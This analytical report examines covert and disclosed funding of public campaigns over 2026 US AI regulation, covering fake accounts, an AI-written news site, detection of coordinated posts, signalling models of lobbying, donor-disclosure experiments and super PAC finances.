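The sponsors on the AI safety side discussed their spending openly with a reporter, while Lorenz learned of Build American AI's campaign because an agency tried to hire her. A proper comparison would also check whether each video named its sponsor where viewers would notice. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the purpose was to close an "awareness gap", which is a more modest claim than having half a million supporters. The Seismic Foundation, which also works on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction lowest among its concerns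 about AI. If extinction moves up that ranking after a few years of sponsored videos, safety groups should mention the videos when they cite the polls. Three of the articles in the Urban Legend campaigns took a cautious or pro-safety line, so somebody who wants more caution about AI may have used that firm too.

### People who do not exist

Influencers have names and faces that their followers know, but sponsors can also invent a speaker, either a supporter or an opponent who embarrasses the other side.

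In 2026 Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. "John Doomer" posed as one of them and used violent language. Two weeks before an attack on the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, it answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". People who took the account for a real activist could easily conclude that those who fear AI are dangerous. That would weaken AI critics' claim to speak for ordinary worried people, without adding any supporters to the pro-AI side.

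The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the super PAC's funding as fact in its headline, but its text claims only that the accounts were tied to people connected to the super PAC. It also says that almost everyone who spread the accounts' content was affiliated with Leading the Future, including its co-head Josh Vlasto. Sharing is poor evidence of authorship, because people often share the worst thing an opponent has said. Proving the headline would require showing who wrote the posts, who paid that person, and whether the payer knew about the posts. Neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project includes a reply from Leading the Future about these accounts. OpenAI has said in general that it does not direct Leading the Future's activities or have any view into its operations.

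There is better evidence about Acutus, a news site with invented reporters. In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to ask for comments on a Tennessee AI bill, and offered only a written interview. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, had received an email from Chen in February, according to its report *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

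Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no editors' names or bylines on the news site Acutus. The site's public code included a button for generating a story draft and a box of suggested questions for "the AI interviewer". The site had also left its editing records open to anyone. In a typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first correction and the last, and someone published it 10 seconds later. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision. Acutus described its work as "independent reporting", and a Harvard professor who gave it a quote said he was pleased to help "a number of independent journalists".

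Who paid for Acutus is harder to establish. Johnston noticed that only four posts on X had linked to the site, and that Patrick Hynes, a Republican publicist, had written or shared two of them. Hynes's firm, Novus Public Affairs, lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. These connections are public, but they don't show that any money reached Acutus through them. Novus has other clients, and only about 15% of the site's articles were about AI. Johnston wrote "if I'm right" in the text, though the headline was more confident.

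Leading the Future's reply supported part of his theory. The super PAC said that it had not known of the platform, that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. So one of its contractors probably did use Acutus. The super PAC did not name the vendor or say what the vendor did there. No public evidence contradicts the claim that the super PAC's leaders didn't know, and sponsors who hire contractors to hire other contractors can often say this truthfully.

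### Letters and replies written by machines

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell a machine's emails from a citizen's. They sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered both kinds at about the same rate on three issues, and answered GPT-3's about two percentage points less often on the other three. The small gap suggests that offices could not reliably pick out the machine's emails, though a reply doesn't mean that an email changed anyone's mind. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did.

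By 2024 people were using language models in the same way on social media. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that posed as conservatives and replied to real users' posts about US elections. The accounts targeted Republicans in primaries and Democrats in general elections, and also pushed particular issues. *PromptPasta*, a 2025 report by the security firm Alethea, described another network that used AI. Some of its accounts encouraged people not to vote, and others warned Trump's supporters about the left. Alethea could not tie the accounts to a sponsor.

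The best-documented automated messages in the fight over AI law are the "Michael Chen" emails, which went to advocates and experts, not to legislators. Build American AI's letter to legislators is an ordinary template that a supporter has to choose to send. An aide who opens 300 identical letters knows that someone organized them. A language model could turn the template into 300 different letters at almost no cost, and the aide would lose that clue.

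### How researchers detect coordination

Investigators detect bought support mostly by looking for things that independent people would be unlikely to have in common. A case from January 2026 shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have let Congress block exports of advanced chips to American adversaries. President Trump approved Nvidia's sale of its H200 chips to China on January 14. Over the next two days, about a dozen conservative accounts with no obvious earlier interest in chip exports attacked the bill. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared their wording.

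| What the posts shared | Accounts | How it could happen without a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing the "AI race" | 8 | People say this in every debate about AI and China |
| The bill would "strip" Trump of power | 7 | It is an ordinary word for this complaint |
| A mention of Hakeem Jeffries | 3 | He leads the House Democrats |
| The phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | 2 | One account copied the other |
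| "AI" typed with a lowercase L in place of the I | 2 | One account copied the other |

The most common matches are the weakest evidence, since many people would use those words anyway. The typo is much stronger evidence, because it usually comes from copying. But the last two rows may simply reflect one person borrowing from two earlier posts, since the account "Not Jerome Powell" is in both pairs and posted after both of the accounts it matched.

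That would not explain why so many accounts started posting about the bill at the same time. It is also suspicious that several posts made the same mistake of blaming Democrats for a bill that only Republicans had sponsored. Model Republic noted that several of the accounts had apparently joined Influenceable's earlier campaigns, but said it could not prove the accounts were paid and that allies might have passed around talking points. Laura Loomer, one of the best-known posters, has strongly denied taking money for her posts in general. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts that Model Republic could reach did not answer its request for comment, though it sent the request on a Friday night.

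False alarms become more likely as researchers search more accounts. Suppose 10,000 people post about a bill in one day. They form about 50 million pairs. If a test for suspicious similarity wrongly flags only one pair in a million, it will still flag about 50 pairs of unconnected people. Real activists are especially likely to trigger the test, because a union that asks its members to post a suggested message at noon will produce similar posts at about the same time.

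Tracked links, like those in the Urban Legend case, avoid much of this trouble. Two people may independently write that America must win the AI race, but they won't independently create links that run through the same marketing firm's counter. If someone innocently copies an influencer's link, it should still carry that influencer's code, so researchers can spot the copy. But this method misses anyone who is paid a flat fee. The parenting influencers in Build American AI's campaign could have posted their videos without any link.

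Software that detects AI writing is more reliable on a large body of text than on one short email. Johnston ran all 94 Acutus articles through a detector called Pangram, which marked 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged one in 20 human-written articles, that would account for only about five of the 94. Detectors also can't be used to identify who paid for the text.

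Finding a campaign also doesn't show that it worked. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six networks that Twitter removed in 2022 after linking them to China and Iran. They had produced 705,864 tweets about the midterm elections, 84% of which got no likes. Acutus, with its four links on X, may have done no better with human readers. Its operators seem to have wanted to reach AI models too, since they set up the site to welcome the programs that collect text for them. If a chatbot repeated an Acutus article to someone who asked about an AI bill, researchers who count likes and shares would miss it.

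## What officials and voters infer from a show of support

A state senator who receives 2,000 letters about a chatbot bill can't ask everyone in her district what they think of it, so she has to guess. One clue is how much trouble people took to write. Sponsors pay for names, posts and letters because they expect officials and voters to judge public opinion this way.

### Effort as a signal

Economists call an action a costly signal when only someone who really holds the view it expresses would find it worth the trouble. Driving two hours to a hearing is a costly signal of concern about a bill, because someone who hardly cared would stay home. Clicking a button is a much weaker signal, because people will do that for causes they soon forget.

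When a sponsor subsidizes a show of support, attending no longer shows how much people care. If the sponsor charters the bus, buys lunch and writes the testimony, people who care only a little may come too, and the committee can't tell them from people who paid their own way.

Public relations firms know which details make a letter look as if it took effort. In *Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) quote the head of one firm, Davies Communications, on how it produced letters. Its staff telephoned people, offered to write for those who had no time, and copied the letter by hand onto "little kitty cat stationery" if the sender was an elderly woman. They used different stamps and envelopes so that the letters would not seem to come from one office. The senders had agreed to the letters, but the handwriting suggested effort they had not made.

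Officials know that lobbies organize some of the mail they receive. Senator Bentsen dismissed his "generated mail", though *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* points out that the story leaves open who produced it. The liquor lobby may have written and mailed the letters itself, or citizens may have signed and mailed letters that the industry had drafted. The difference should matter to an official, because a citizen's signature is evidence of at least mild agreement, while a letter that no citizen saw shows only that the lobby had money to spend.

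### How far a campaign should move an official

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.3 chance that support for a bill is broad. If support is broad, she expects to see a campaign for the bill with probability 0.8. If it is narrow, few people will make the effort, and she expects a campaign with probability only 0.1. When a campaign appears, she should believe that support is broad with probability

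(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

Suppose a sponsor is secretly ready to pay for a campaign, so that one appears with probability 0.7 even when support is narrow. The correct probability that support is broad is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or about 0.33. An official who doesn't know about the sponsor will still put it at 0.77, although the campaign is almost no evidence of broad support.

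| How often a sponsor secretly pays | Chance of a campaign if support is narrow | Correct belief after a campaign | Correct belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Half the time | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Always | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The middle row describes an official who knows that sponsors pay in secret about half the time but can't tell when. She has to discount every campaign, so a group with no sponsor moves her estimate only to 0.46 instead of 0.77. Honest groups would therefore benefit from disclosure, which would let her tell them apart from groups with secret sponsors.

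Even in the last row, her belief after a campaign is slightly above the 0.3 she started with. A subsidized campaign is therefore still weak evidence of support, and critics are also wrong to treat a group's funding as proof that nobody agrees with it.

Counting campaigns can mislead an official further. If she sees two and assumes they are independent and unpaid, her belief should rise from 0.77 to about 0.96. But if one sponsor arranged both, and would never have arranged only one, the second gives her no further evidence. Officials may make a similar mistake when a company and one of its grantees both comment on a federal rule, because few would look up the grant.

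### What happens when a company can pay in secret

Tom Lyon, the Michigan professor who said that OpenAI's child safety coalition met the definition of astroturfing, had modeled such campaigns with John Maxwell of Indiana University more than 20 years earlier. In their model, an official can't check for herself how much harm a project would do, so she has to learn it from people who want to influence her. An official trying to learn how many people support a bill faces the same problem.

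Lyon and Maxwell's model has three players. An official chooses how strict a rule should be, p, and wants it to match the harm, θ, which is either low or high with equal probability. Her loss is (p − θ)², so a large mistake is much worse for her than a small one. An interest group knows the harm, but its ideal rule differs from hers by a bias, δ, and lobbying costs it l. Its loss is (p − θ − δ)² + l. The third player is a company whose loss is βp², where β measures how badly strict rules hurt it. The company wants the laxest possible rule whatever the harm, so the official learns nothing when it lobbies her directly.

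For example, suppose the right strictness for a rule is 2 if harm is low and 4 if it is high. The group is a business association that wants a rule 2 points laxer than the official does, and lobbying costs it 6. The official believes that harm is low if the association lobbies and high if it doesn't.

| Actual harm | Association's loss if it lobbies and the rule is 2 | Its loss if it stays quiet and the rule is 4 | What it does |
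|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2² + 6 = 10 | 4² = 16 | Lobbies |
| High | 0² + 6 = 6 | 2² = 4 | Stays quiet |

The association is biased, yet the official can learn the truth from whether it lobbies, because it lobbies only when a strict rule would be badly wrong. This works only if lobbying costs between 4 and 12. If it cost less, the association would lobby in both cases, and if it cost more, it would never lobby, so the official would learn nothing either way. A web form or a language model that makes letters almost free can therefore destroy the signal even when nobody pays anyone.

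Suppose the company learns that harm is high. The association would lose 2 more by lobbying than by staying quiet, so a secret payment of slightly more than 2 persuades it to lobby. The official infers from the lobbying that harm is low and sets the rule at 2. If β is 1, the company's loss falls from 16 to 4, a saving much larger than its payment. The association still bears about two-thirds of the cost of lobbying, and it sincerely prefers the laxer rule.

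The official may come to expect this. If she thinks the association will lobby whatever the harm, she learns nothing from its lobbying and sets the rule at 3, the average. The company still gains from paying when harm is high, since its loss falls from 16 to 9 and the association now needs a payment of only slightly more than 3. But when harm is low, the association lobbies at its own expense and gets a rule of 3 instead of 2, which is half of what it would have won if the official had trusted its lobbying.

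She could instead employ staff to investigate campaigns. In this example, they would have to audit about 63% of campaigns before secret payments stopped being worthwhile for the company. The more the group already agrees with the company, the less the company needs to pay it, and the more often she has to audit.

Lyon and Maxwell show that the official does better if the law makes the company disclose what it spends on such lobbying. She can then ignore company-funded campaigns, so the company has no reason to fund them, and she can again learn the truth from the association's choice. Disclosure helps her even if audits already deter secret payments, because she no longer has to pay for the audits. But the proof assumes that disclosure is complete, that the official sees it, and that she knows the group's bias exactly, which no real official does.

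### When a company pays openly

Disclosure doesn't solve every problem in the model, because a company can also gain by funding a group openly. Lyon and Maxwell call this the "bear hug". The company pays a group, often an opponent, either to lobby regardless of what it learns or never to lobby at all. The official knows about the payment, so she can't learn anything from whether the group lobbies, and she sets a rule suited to the average case.

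The company benefits because each increase in strictness hurts it more than the last. With β at 1, it loses 9 if the rule is certain to be 3, but an average of 10 if the rule is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The payment works like insurance against the worst result, and the company would pay up to 1 for it. An environmental group with the opposite bias to the association's and the same lobbying costs would want at least 4 to lobby in both cases, so the two could not agree. They could if strict rules hurt the company five times as much, because it would then pay up to 5. Paying for silence is cheaper, but Lyon and Maxwell note that a group may not want to be seen taking what looks like a bribe. They cite the oil company Shell, which gave environmental groups space in its educational materials after opponents stopped it from sinking an oil storage platform at sea.

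The bear hug works only if the company offers the money before it knows how much harm there is, since otherwise the offer would reveal what it knows. The company also has to tie the money to one issue, because a general gift may pay for unrelated work. Even then, the two sides may later want to cancel the deal. If harm turns out to be low, a company and a like-minded group would both want the official to know it, so a contract that pays an ally to lobby in every case always collapses. Deals with opponents are more likely to last, because the two sides want different rules.

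Lyon and Maxwell expect the bear hug where there is real scientific uncertainty, as there is about the most severe AI risks. Their point about general gifts suggests that unrestricted grants to community groups would do less to blunt lobbying than money for work on a particular bill. But their model assumes that the company always wants a laxer rule, while Anthropic openly funds a group that campaigns for stricter ones. Still, if Public First Action would campaign for safeguards and Build American AI against them whatever researchers discovered, an official can learn very little about the risks from either campaign.

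Competition between groups helps her only partly. If she can no longer trust one group, she may turn to another, so the company has to pay both. But if groups on both sides campaign at once, she may reasonably settle on the average rule, and a company that knows harm is high can then still profit from secretly funding its side.

Companies can also quiet critics by making a product safe enough that even the worst case isn't worth lobbying about. Lyon and Maxwell find that this, too, leaves the official with less information, though she prefers it to the bear hug because the harm is smaller. One improvement can quiet many groups, while a company has to give each group a separate grant.

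### What voters do when they learn who paid

Most experiments on sponsorship test voters, not officials, and use election advertisements. Researchers write one advertisement, vary only what viewers learn about its sponsor, and compare the viewers' opinions of the candidates.

Attack ads often work better when they come from an unfamiliar group than from a candidate. The political scientists Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov showed people positive advertisements for two candidates and then an attack on one of them. The attack named as its sponsor the opposing candidate, an invented group called "Citizens for a Better State Government", or no one. According to Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012), the group's version worked better than the candidate's because viewers punished the candidate for attacking a rival but had no similar way to punish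 a group they had never heard of. They did not find the group's version more persuasive.

Naming the donors can reduce this advantage. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) tested a real attack ad from the 2010 Missouri Senate race, in which the super PAC American Crossroads criticized the Democrat Robin Carnahan. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), 1,213 people took part. Those who saw the ad and then a list of the group's top five donors, with amounts, were more supportive of Carnahan. A news article that named the top donors had no apparent effect. An article about the group keeping its donors secret weakened the ad more than the list did.

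*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) used an invented attack advertisement and varied whether a candidate or an unknown group had sponsored it, whether the group's donors were large or small, and whether viewers learned about the donors from news reports or from the advertisement itself. The group's attack was again more effective than the candidate's, but disclosing the donors made the two about equally effective. Groups with small donors gained no advantage over groups with large ones, even though money from thousands of ordinary people is better evidence of support than money from four millionaires. This result counts against the idea that disclosure rewards broad support.

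The two teams later worked together on a larger experiment with weaker results. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to read about an invented state senate race and watch an ad attacking the incumbent. They varied only the notice at the end of the ad. The ad cut the incumbent's favorability by more than one point on a five-point scale whichever notice people saw.

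| Notice at the end | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Opposing candidate paid | Did significantly less damage to the incumbent's favorability than no notice |
| Group paid, with its top donors and their amounts | Did somewhat less damage than no notice, but not significantly |
| Group paid, in the standard wording | No significant difference from no notice |
| Group paid and "does not disclose the identity of its donors" | Generally failed to weaken the attack |

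People who saw the list of top donors were more willing to vote for the incumbent than people who read that the group kept its donors secret, but not significantly more willing than people who saw no notice. Dowling and colleagues conclude that a top-donor notice "may be an effective reform", and their results support little more than that. They also note that the advertisement mentioned "special interests", so every viewer may already have been thinking about money.

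This result conflicts with the earlier finding that secrecy hurts a group. The format could explain the difference, since a whole article about hidden donors is much harder to miss than a clause at the end of an advertisement. Dowling and colleagues suggest that the clause was too subtle. If so, the wording and placement that the law requires for a notice matter a great deal.

Other tests also suggest that a sponsor's name alone has little effect. The political scientist Matthew Lesenyie compared different states' disclosure rules and found that, in most cases, an advertisement with the standard federal notice worked no differently from one with no notice. YouGov told people about different sponsors of a hypothetical advertisement and found that average support for the candidate barely moved. YouGov called this result only suggestive because people read a short text instead of watching an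 advertisement.

Front groups' material can also change readers' views. In an experiment on global warming, people who read front groups' websites became less certain that humans were causing it than people who read grassroots groups' websites. But the two sets of websites made different arguments, so this is better evidence that the arguments raised doubt than that concealing the groups' backers did.

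### Does knowing the donors help people judge?

Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* makes the most thorough case against relying on disclosure. The publisher is an association of donors, who have an interest in the subject, but the author, political economist David Primo, had full editorial control and cites research that anyone can check.

Primo argues that a donor's name matters only if it adds to what people already know. In his experiment, some people read a short description of a ballot measure, others also read voter guides and news articles, and a third group read articles that included donor information. The third group was no better than the second at identifying where interest groups stood on the measure. But his donor information appeared in news articles, where Dowling and Wichowsky also found that naming donors had no effect.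 And people may know what insurance companies want without knowing that those companies pay for a group with "citizens" in its name.

Better evidence for his view comes from a later experiment in which 390 people chose between invented candidates for governor. Some saw only how each campaign had raised its money, and they avoided candidates who relied heavily on one donor. Among those who also saw the candidates' party, ideology and experience, only money from inside the state still made a difference. Listing the largest donor's identity as "not disclosed" had no significant effect, even among people who saw only the finances.

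Some voters draw the wrong conclusions from information about who supports a politician or ballot measure. Philanthropy Roundtable describes work by Broockman and colleagues on "heuristic projection", in which voters assume that a group they don't know agrees with them. A voter who favors redistribution might learn that Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, gave her representative a perfect score. If she has never heard of the group, she may like the representative more. Politically knowledgeable people made this mistake too. In another experiment by Boudreau and MacKenzie, knowledgeable voters used information about a ballot measure's donors, while less informed voters sometimes misread it and chose against their own interests.

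Primo also thinks that disclosure can distort debate by making an advertisement less effective for reasons unrelated to its argument. That would be unfair if viewers had judged the advertisement correctly before learning who paid for it. But if they had taken the "citizens" in the group's name literally, learning about the donors corrects a mistake. An experiment that measures only support for a candidate can't distinguish distortion from correction. Researchers would also have to ask viewers how many people they thought were behind the group and compare their answers with the actual number.

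### Whether exposure harms honest groups

In the example with Bayes' rule, an official who knows that some campaigns have hidden sponsors trusts all campaigns less. Ordinary people might react to a scandal the same way. If they learn that a company created one parents' group, they may doubt the next one too.

In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Le (2022) start from the view, common among sociologists, that people usually trust advocacy organizations to be authentic agents of those they speak for, and conclude that astroturfing harms this trust. Lock and Seele asked people to judge organizations in short invented scenarios. Participants saw an organization that astroturfed as barely trustworthy or authentic, and they trusted it even less if they thought astroturfing was common. Because the experiment measured trust in the organization that had astroturfed, it shows the harm to an organization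 that gets caught more clearly than the harm to other organizations.

If the harm does spread, a front group's allies also have reason to complain about it. They might prefer to stay silent about its fake support, but they may lose credibility when someone exposes it. An opponent could benefit from persuading people that all public support is fake, particularly if it has little public support of its own. Even false accusations of astroturfing could therefore do some of the same damage as astroturfing.

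### What this can tell us about AI money

In both the model and the experiments, hidden sponsorship can make a message more effective, and naming donors can weaken it. But the official in Lyon and Maxwell's model grows suspicious of any campaign that might have a secret sponsor, while most voters in the experiments did not. They often treated an unknown group more kindly than a candidate whose motives were obvious. Sponsors of vaguely named groups may therefore benefit more from real audiences than the model implies.

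None of these experiments tested how people respond to AI money, which could matter more than money in an ordinary election. Party labels overwhelmed financial information in the governor experiment, but the fight over AI law doesn't divide neatly by party, and both coalitions fund Republicans and Democrats. The same participants also voted on ballot measures. Information about money made little difference on familiar issues such as marijuana, but it seemed to matter on an obscure bond for sewage works. For many people, the question of who should regulate AI models is probably unfamiliar too.

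A donor's name helps only people who know what the donor wants, and in this field that is hard to guess. Someone who learns that an AI company paid for a message in favor of AI regulation might conclude either that the rules must suit the company or that the danger must be serious if even the industry admits it. The groups' own names are no more helpful. Names like "Public First" and "Build American AI" invite heuristic projection because almost anyone could imagine agreeing with them.

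Results about voters may not apply to officials. A legislator has staff who can telephone the people on a list, and she deals with the same lobbyists year after year. But she also gets many more letters than her staff can check, and Kreps and Kriner's email experiment suggests that legislators' offices have trouble recognizing even machine-written ones. Researchers could show legislative aides the same stack of letters about an AI bill, tell only some aides who paid to collect the letters, and ask every aide what share of the district they think supports the bill.

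## What donors must disclose and where their names disappear

Officials and voters can discount a sponsor's message only if they know who the sponsor is. How much they can find out depends on the type of group, and both AI coalitions use super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits.

A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit files a yearly tax return that shows how much it raised, but since 2020 it has not had to name its donors, even to the IRS. Most groups' returns for 2026 are due in May 2027, and they can ask for six more months. According to the news outlet NOTUS, these nonprofits can run "issue ads" that name a politician and grade their record on AI without triggering donor disclosure, as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Broadcast ads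 that name a candidate shortly before an election are a partial exception.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Money given to Leading the Future is easy to trace. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman in September 2025, and $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in two installments. The committee then pays its affiliates, which buy the advertisements. Bellingcat's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the committee had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission.

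Think Big ran an ad in Utah praising a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission ran one in Texas praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI, so viewers could not have guessed that the same few people had paid for both, or why. But a viewer who looked up the committee named in either ad could have traced the money to the Brockmans in two steps.

Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors, and Leading the Future can't be its main source of money. Apart from the $40 million it paid its two super PACs, Leading the Future had spent only about $12 million. Axios reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash in August. Even if it had received the whole $12 million, about $38 million must have come from elsewhere. The two super PACs could have passed on a little more, but they spent most of their money on candidates. Transformer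 wrote in April that Build American AI "almost certainly" had undisclosed donors, and these figures all but prove it. Those donors may be the same investors who gave to Leading the Future.

### Public First Action and the $5.5 million

In the Public First network, donors give privately to Public First Action, which passes money to its three super PACs as dark money.

Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of this election money came from undisclosed donors. Filings up to the end of March showed that Public First Action had given its super PACs at least that much. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Money given to these super PACs is for federal elections, so it must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. Citation Needed lists seven transfers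 from December 24, 2025 to February 24, 2026 that add up to $5.55 million.

The same reasoning now gives a figure more than four times as large. By September 30, the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, according to their pages on Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Koltai found another $1 million for the third committee, Public First. The total is $24.3 million, or about 82% of what the three super PACs had raised, not counting transfers among themselves. On the other side, Leading the Future's super PACs have named a person or company as the source of almost every dollar. Transformer's criticism of Public First Action was therefore fair, and it has become stronger since April.

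The calculation excludes Anthropic as a company, but not its staff or founders, who could be among the unnamed donors. It also depends on Public First Action having kept to Anthropic's condition.

Even if a group fully honors a company's condition that its money not be spent on elections, the money may still affect them. Suppose other donors give a group $30 million, and it plans to spend half on elections and half on public education. A company then adds $20 million for education only. The group can now spend all $30 million on elections, double what it had planned, and still spend more on education than it had planned, though none of the company's money goes to a campaign. All but $50,000 of the $5.55 million moved between February 17 and 24, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The timing could be a coincidence, since the first congressional primaries were in early March.

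Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 under his own name to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Many political groups do it, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, so it is reasonable to hold it to a higher standard.

### How much Anthropic gave

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two gifts of $20 million each, announced in February and July 2026. Lower figures are out of date. For instance, Citation Needed's October page on the network still listed only the first gift.

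The purpose of the first gift caused some confusion. Anthropic's February announcement did not mention any limit on using the money in elections, and Bloomberg Government's headline that day was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Transformer reported in April that the company had ruled out using the money in federal elections. In July, Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local race.

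Public First Action's own fundraising total suggests that most of its money comes from donors other than Anthropic. At the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. Anthropic had therefore provided at most a quarter of the money, and at most about 40% after the July gift. These figures are hard to reconcile with Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. Critics who call the group an Anthropic front may be overstating the company's role, but the group can't easily rebut them while it keeps its other donors secret.

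### Gifts in a "personal capacity"

The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as individuals. The president of a company with federal contracts may legally give to a super PAC even though the company may not. Transformer reported that Perplexity, a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

Records can also fail to connect a donor's personal gifts to a company. Transformer's *Leading the Future*, a page of the same tracker, lists Greg Brockman's employer as OpenAI, but the entry for Anna Brockman reads "information requested per best efforts", which committees write when a donor has not named an employer after being asked. Trackers often match gifts to companies by employer, so an automatic search for OpenAI money might find only half of what the couple gave.

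A gift from a donor's own bank account may still represent the donor's company. Andreessen and Horowitz gave identical sums on the same two days, which looks like a joint decision by the heads of an investment firm. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. The employees evidently thought his gifts reflected on the company.

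If Brockman's gifts are attributed to OpenAI, gifts from Anthropic's leaders should be attributed to Anthropic. Citation Needed lists six gifts totaling $3.15 million from Anthropic staff to the Public First super PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Anthropic's ban on election use doesn't apply to these gifts because they are personal. The company also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each a year.

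### Meta's own committees

Meta set up its own committees instead of joining Leading the Future. The news aggregator Particle News puts Meta's funding at $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million for new partisan committees, though the $45 million may be part of the $65 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker with no named author, counted only $1.9 million of Meta's spending by June 22. Neither source is strong, so these figures are rough.

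A committee with one corporate funder is simpler to understand than either large network. But a voter can't tell from the name "American Technology Excellence Project" that Meta is paying. Meta also directs much of its effort at state elections, so its reports are spread across state agencies with different rules.

### Announced, raised and spent

Political groups announce large totals partly to frighten opponents, and the totals can include money that donors have promised but not yet given. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but election filings show much less.

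| Group | Announced | Raised, from filings | Spent or passed on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its super PACs | Over $125 million (February 2026); over $140 million with affiliates (April) | About $76 million (November) | $37.3 million on candidates (November) | Axios; Citation Needed |
| Build American AI | Probably part of the $140 million | No public filing of donors | Unknown; $50 million in cash (August) | Axios |
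| Public First Action | Over $80 million (June), then $20 million from Anthropic (July) | No public filing of donors | $24.3 million to its super PACs (September 30) | Axios; Anthropic; Koltai |
| The three Public First super PACs | | $29.7 million, mostly from Public First Action (September 30) | $26.4 million on candidates (December 1) | Transformer; Citation Needed |
| Meta's committees | $45 million or more | | $1.9 million (June 22) | Particle News; *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* |

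The donation figures leave out the last weeks of the campaign, on which super PACs had until December 3 to report.

Citation Needed gives a higher total for the Leading the Future network, $80.8 million, but the donors it names gave only about $76 million. The difference is almost exactly $5 million, the size of each early transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big, so the higher total seems to count one of those transfers twice. Koltai writes that FEC filings show $125 million in donations, but that figure matches what Leading the Future had announced in February, not what the trackers found in the filings.

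The amounts in the two networks' latest announcements, plus Anthropic's July gift, total more than $240 million. Filings name the original donors of about $81 million, and Anthropic voluntarily announced its $40 million gift. The remaining $119 million or so either came from donors the public can't identify or was never received.

### Names that arrive after the vote

Even when a super PAC must name its donors, voters may not learn the names until after an election. Amodei gave his $1 million on May 4. The gift would have appeared in the April through June report that Public First (2026) filed on July 15, and the Washington Examiner covered it the next day. Alex Bores, whom the network had spent $13.2 million to support, had lost his primary in June. The other five gifts from Anthropic staff on Citation Needed's list were also made that quarter, so New York's voters could not have weighed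 them either.

A clearer case on Leading the Future's side is Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favor data centers. It began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.51 million to support Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina. On December 1, Transformer's *Building the Future* still showed no donations because its latest figures were for September 30. Citation Needed says the committee has the same core backers as the rest of the network, which is likely, but its donors had not appeared in the filings that either tracker used.

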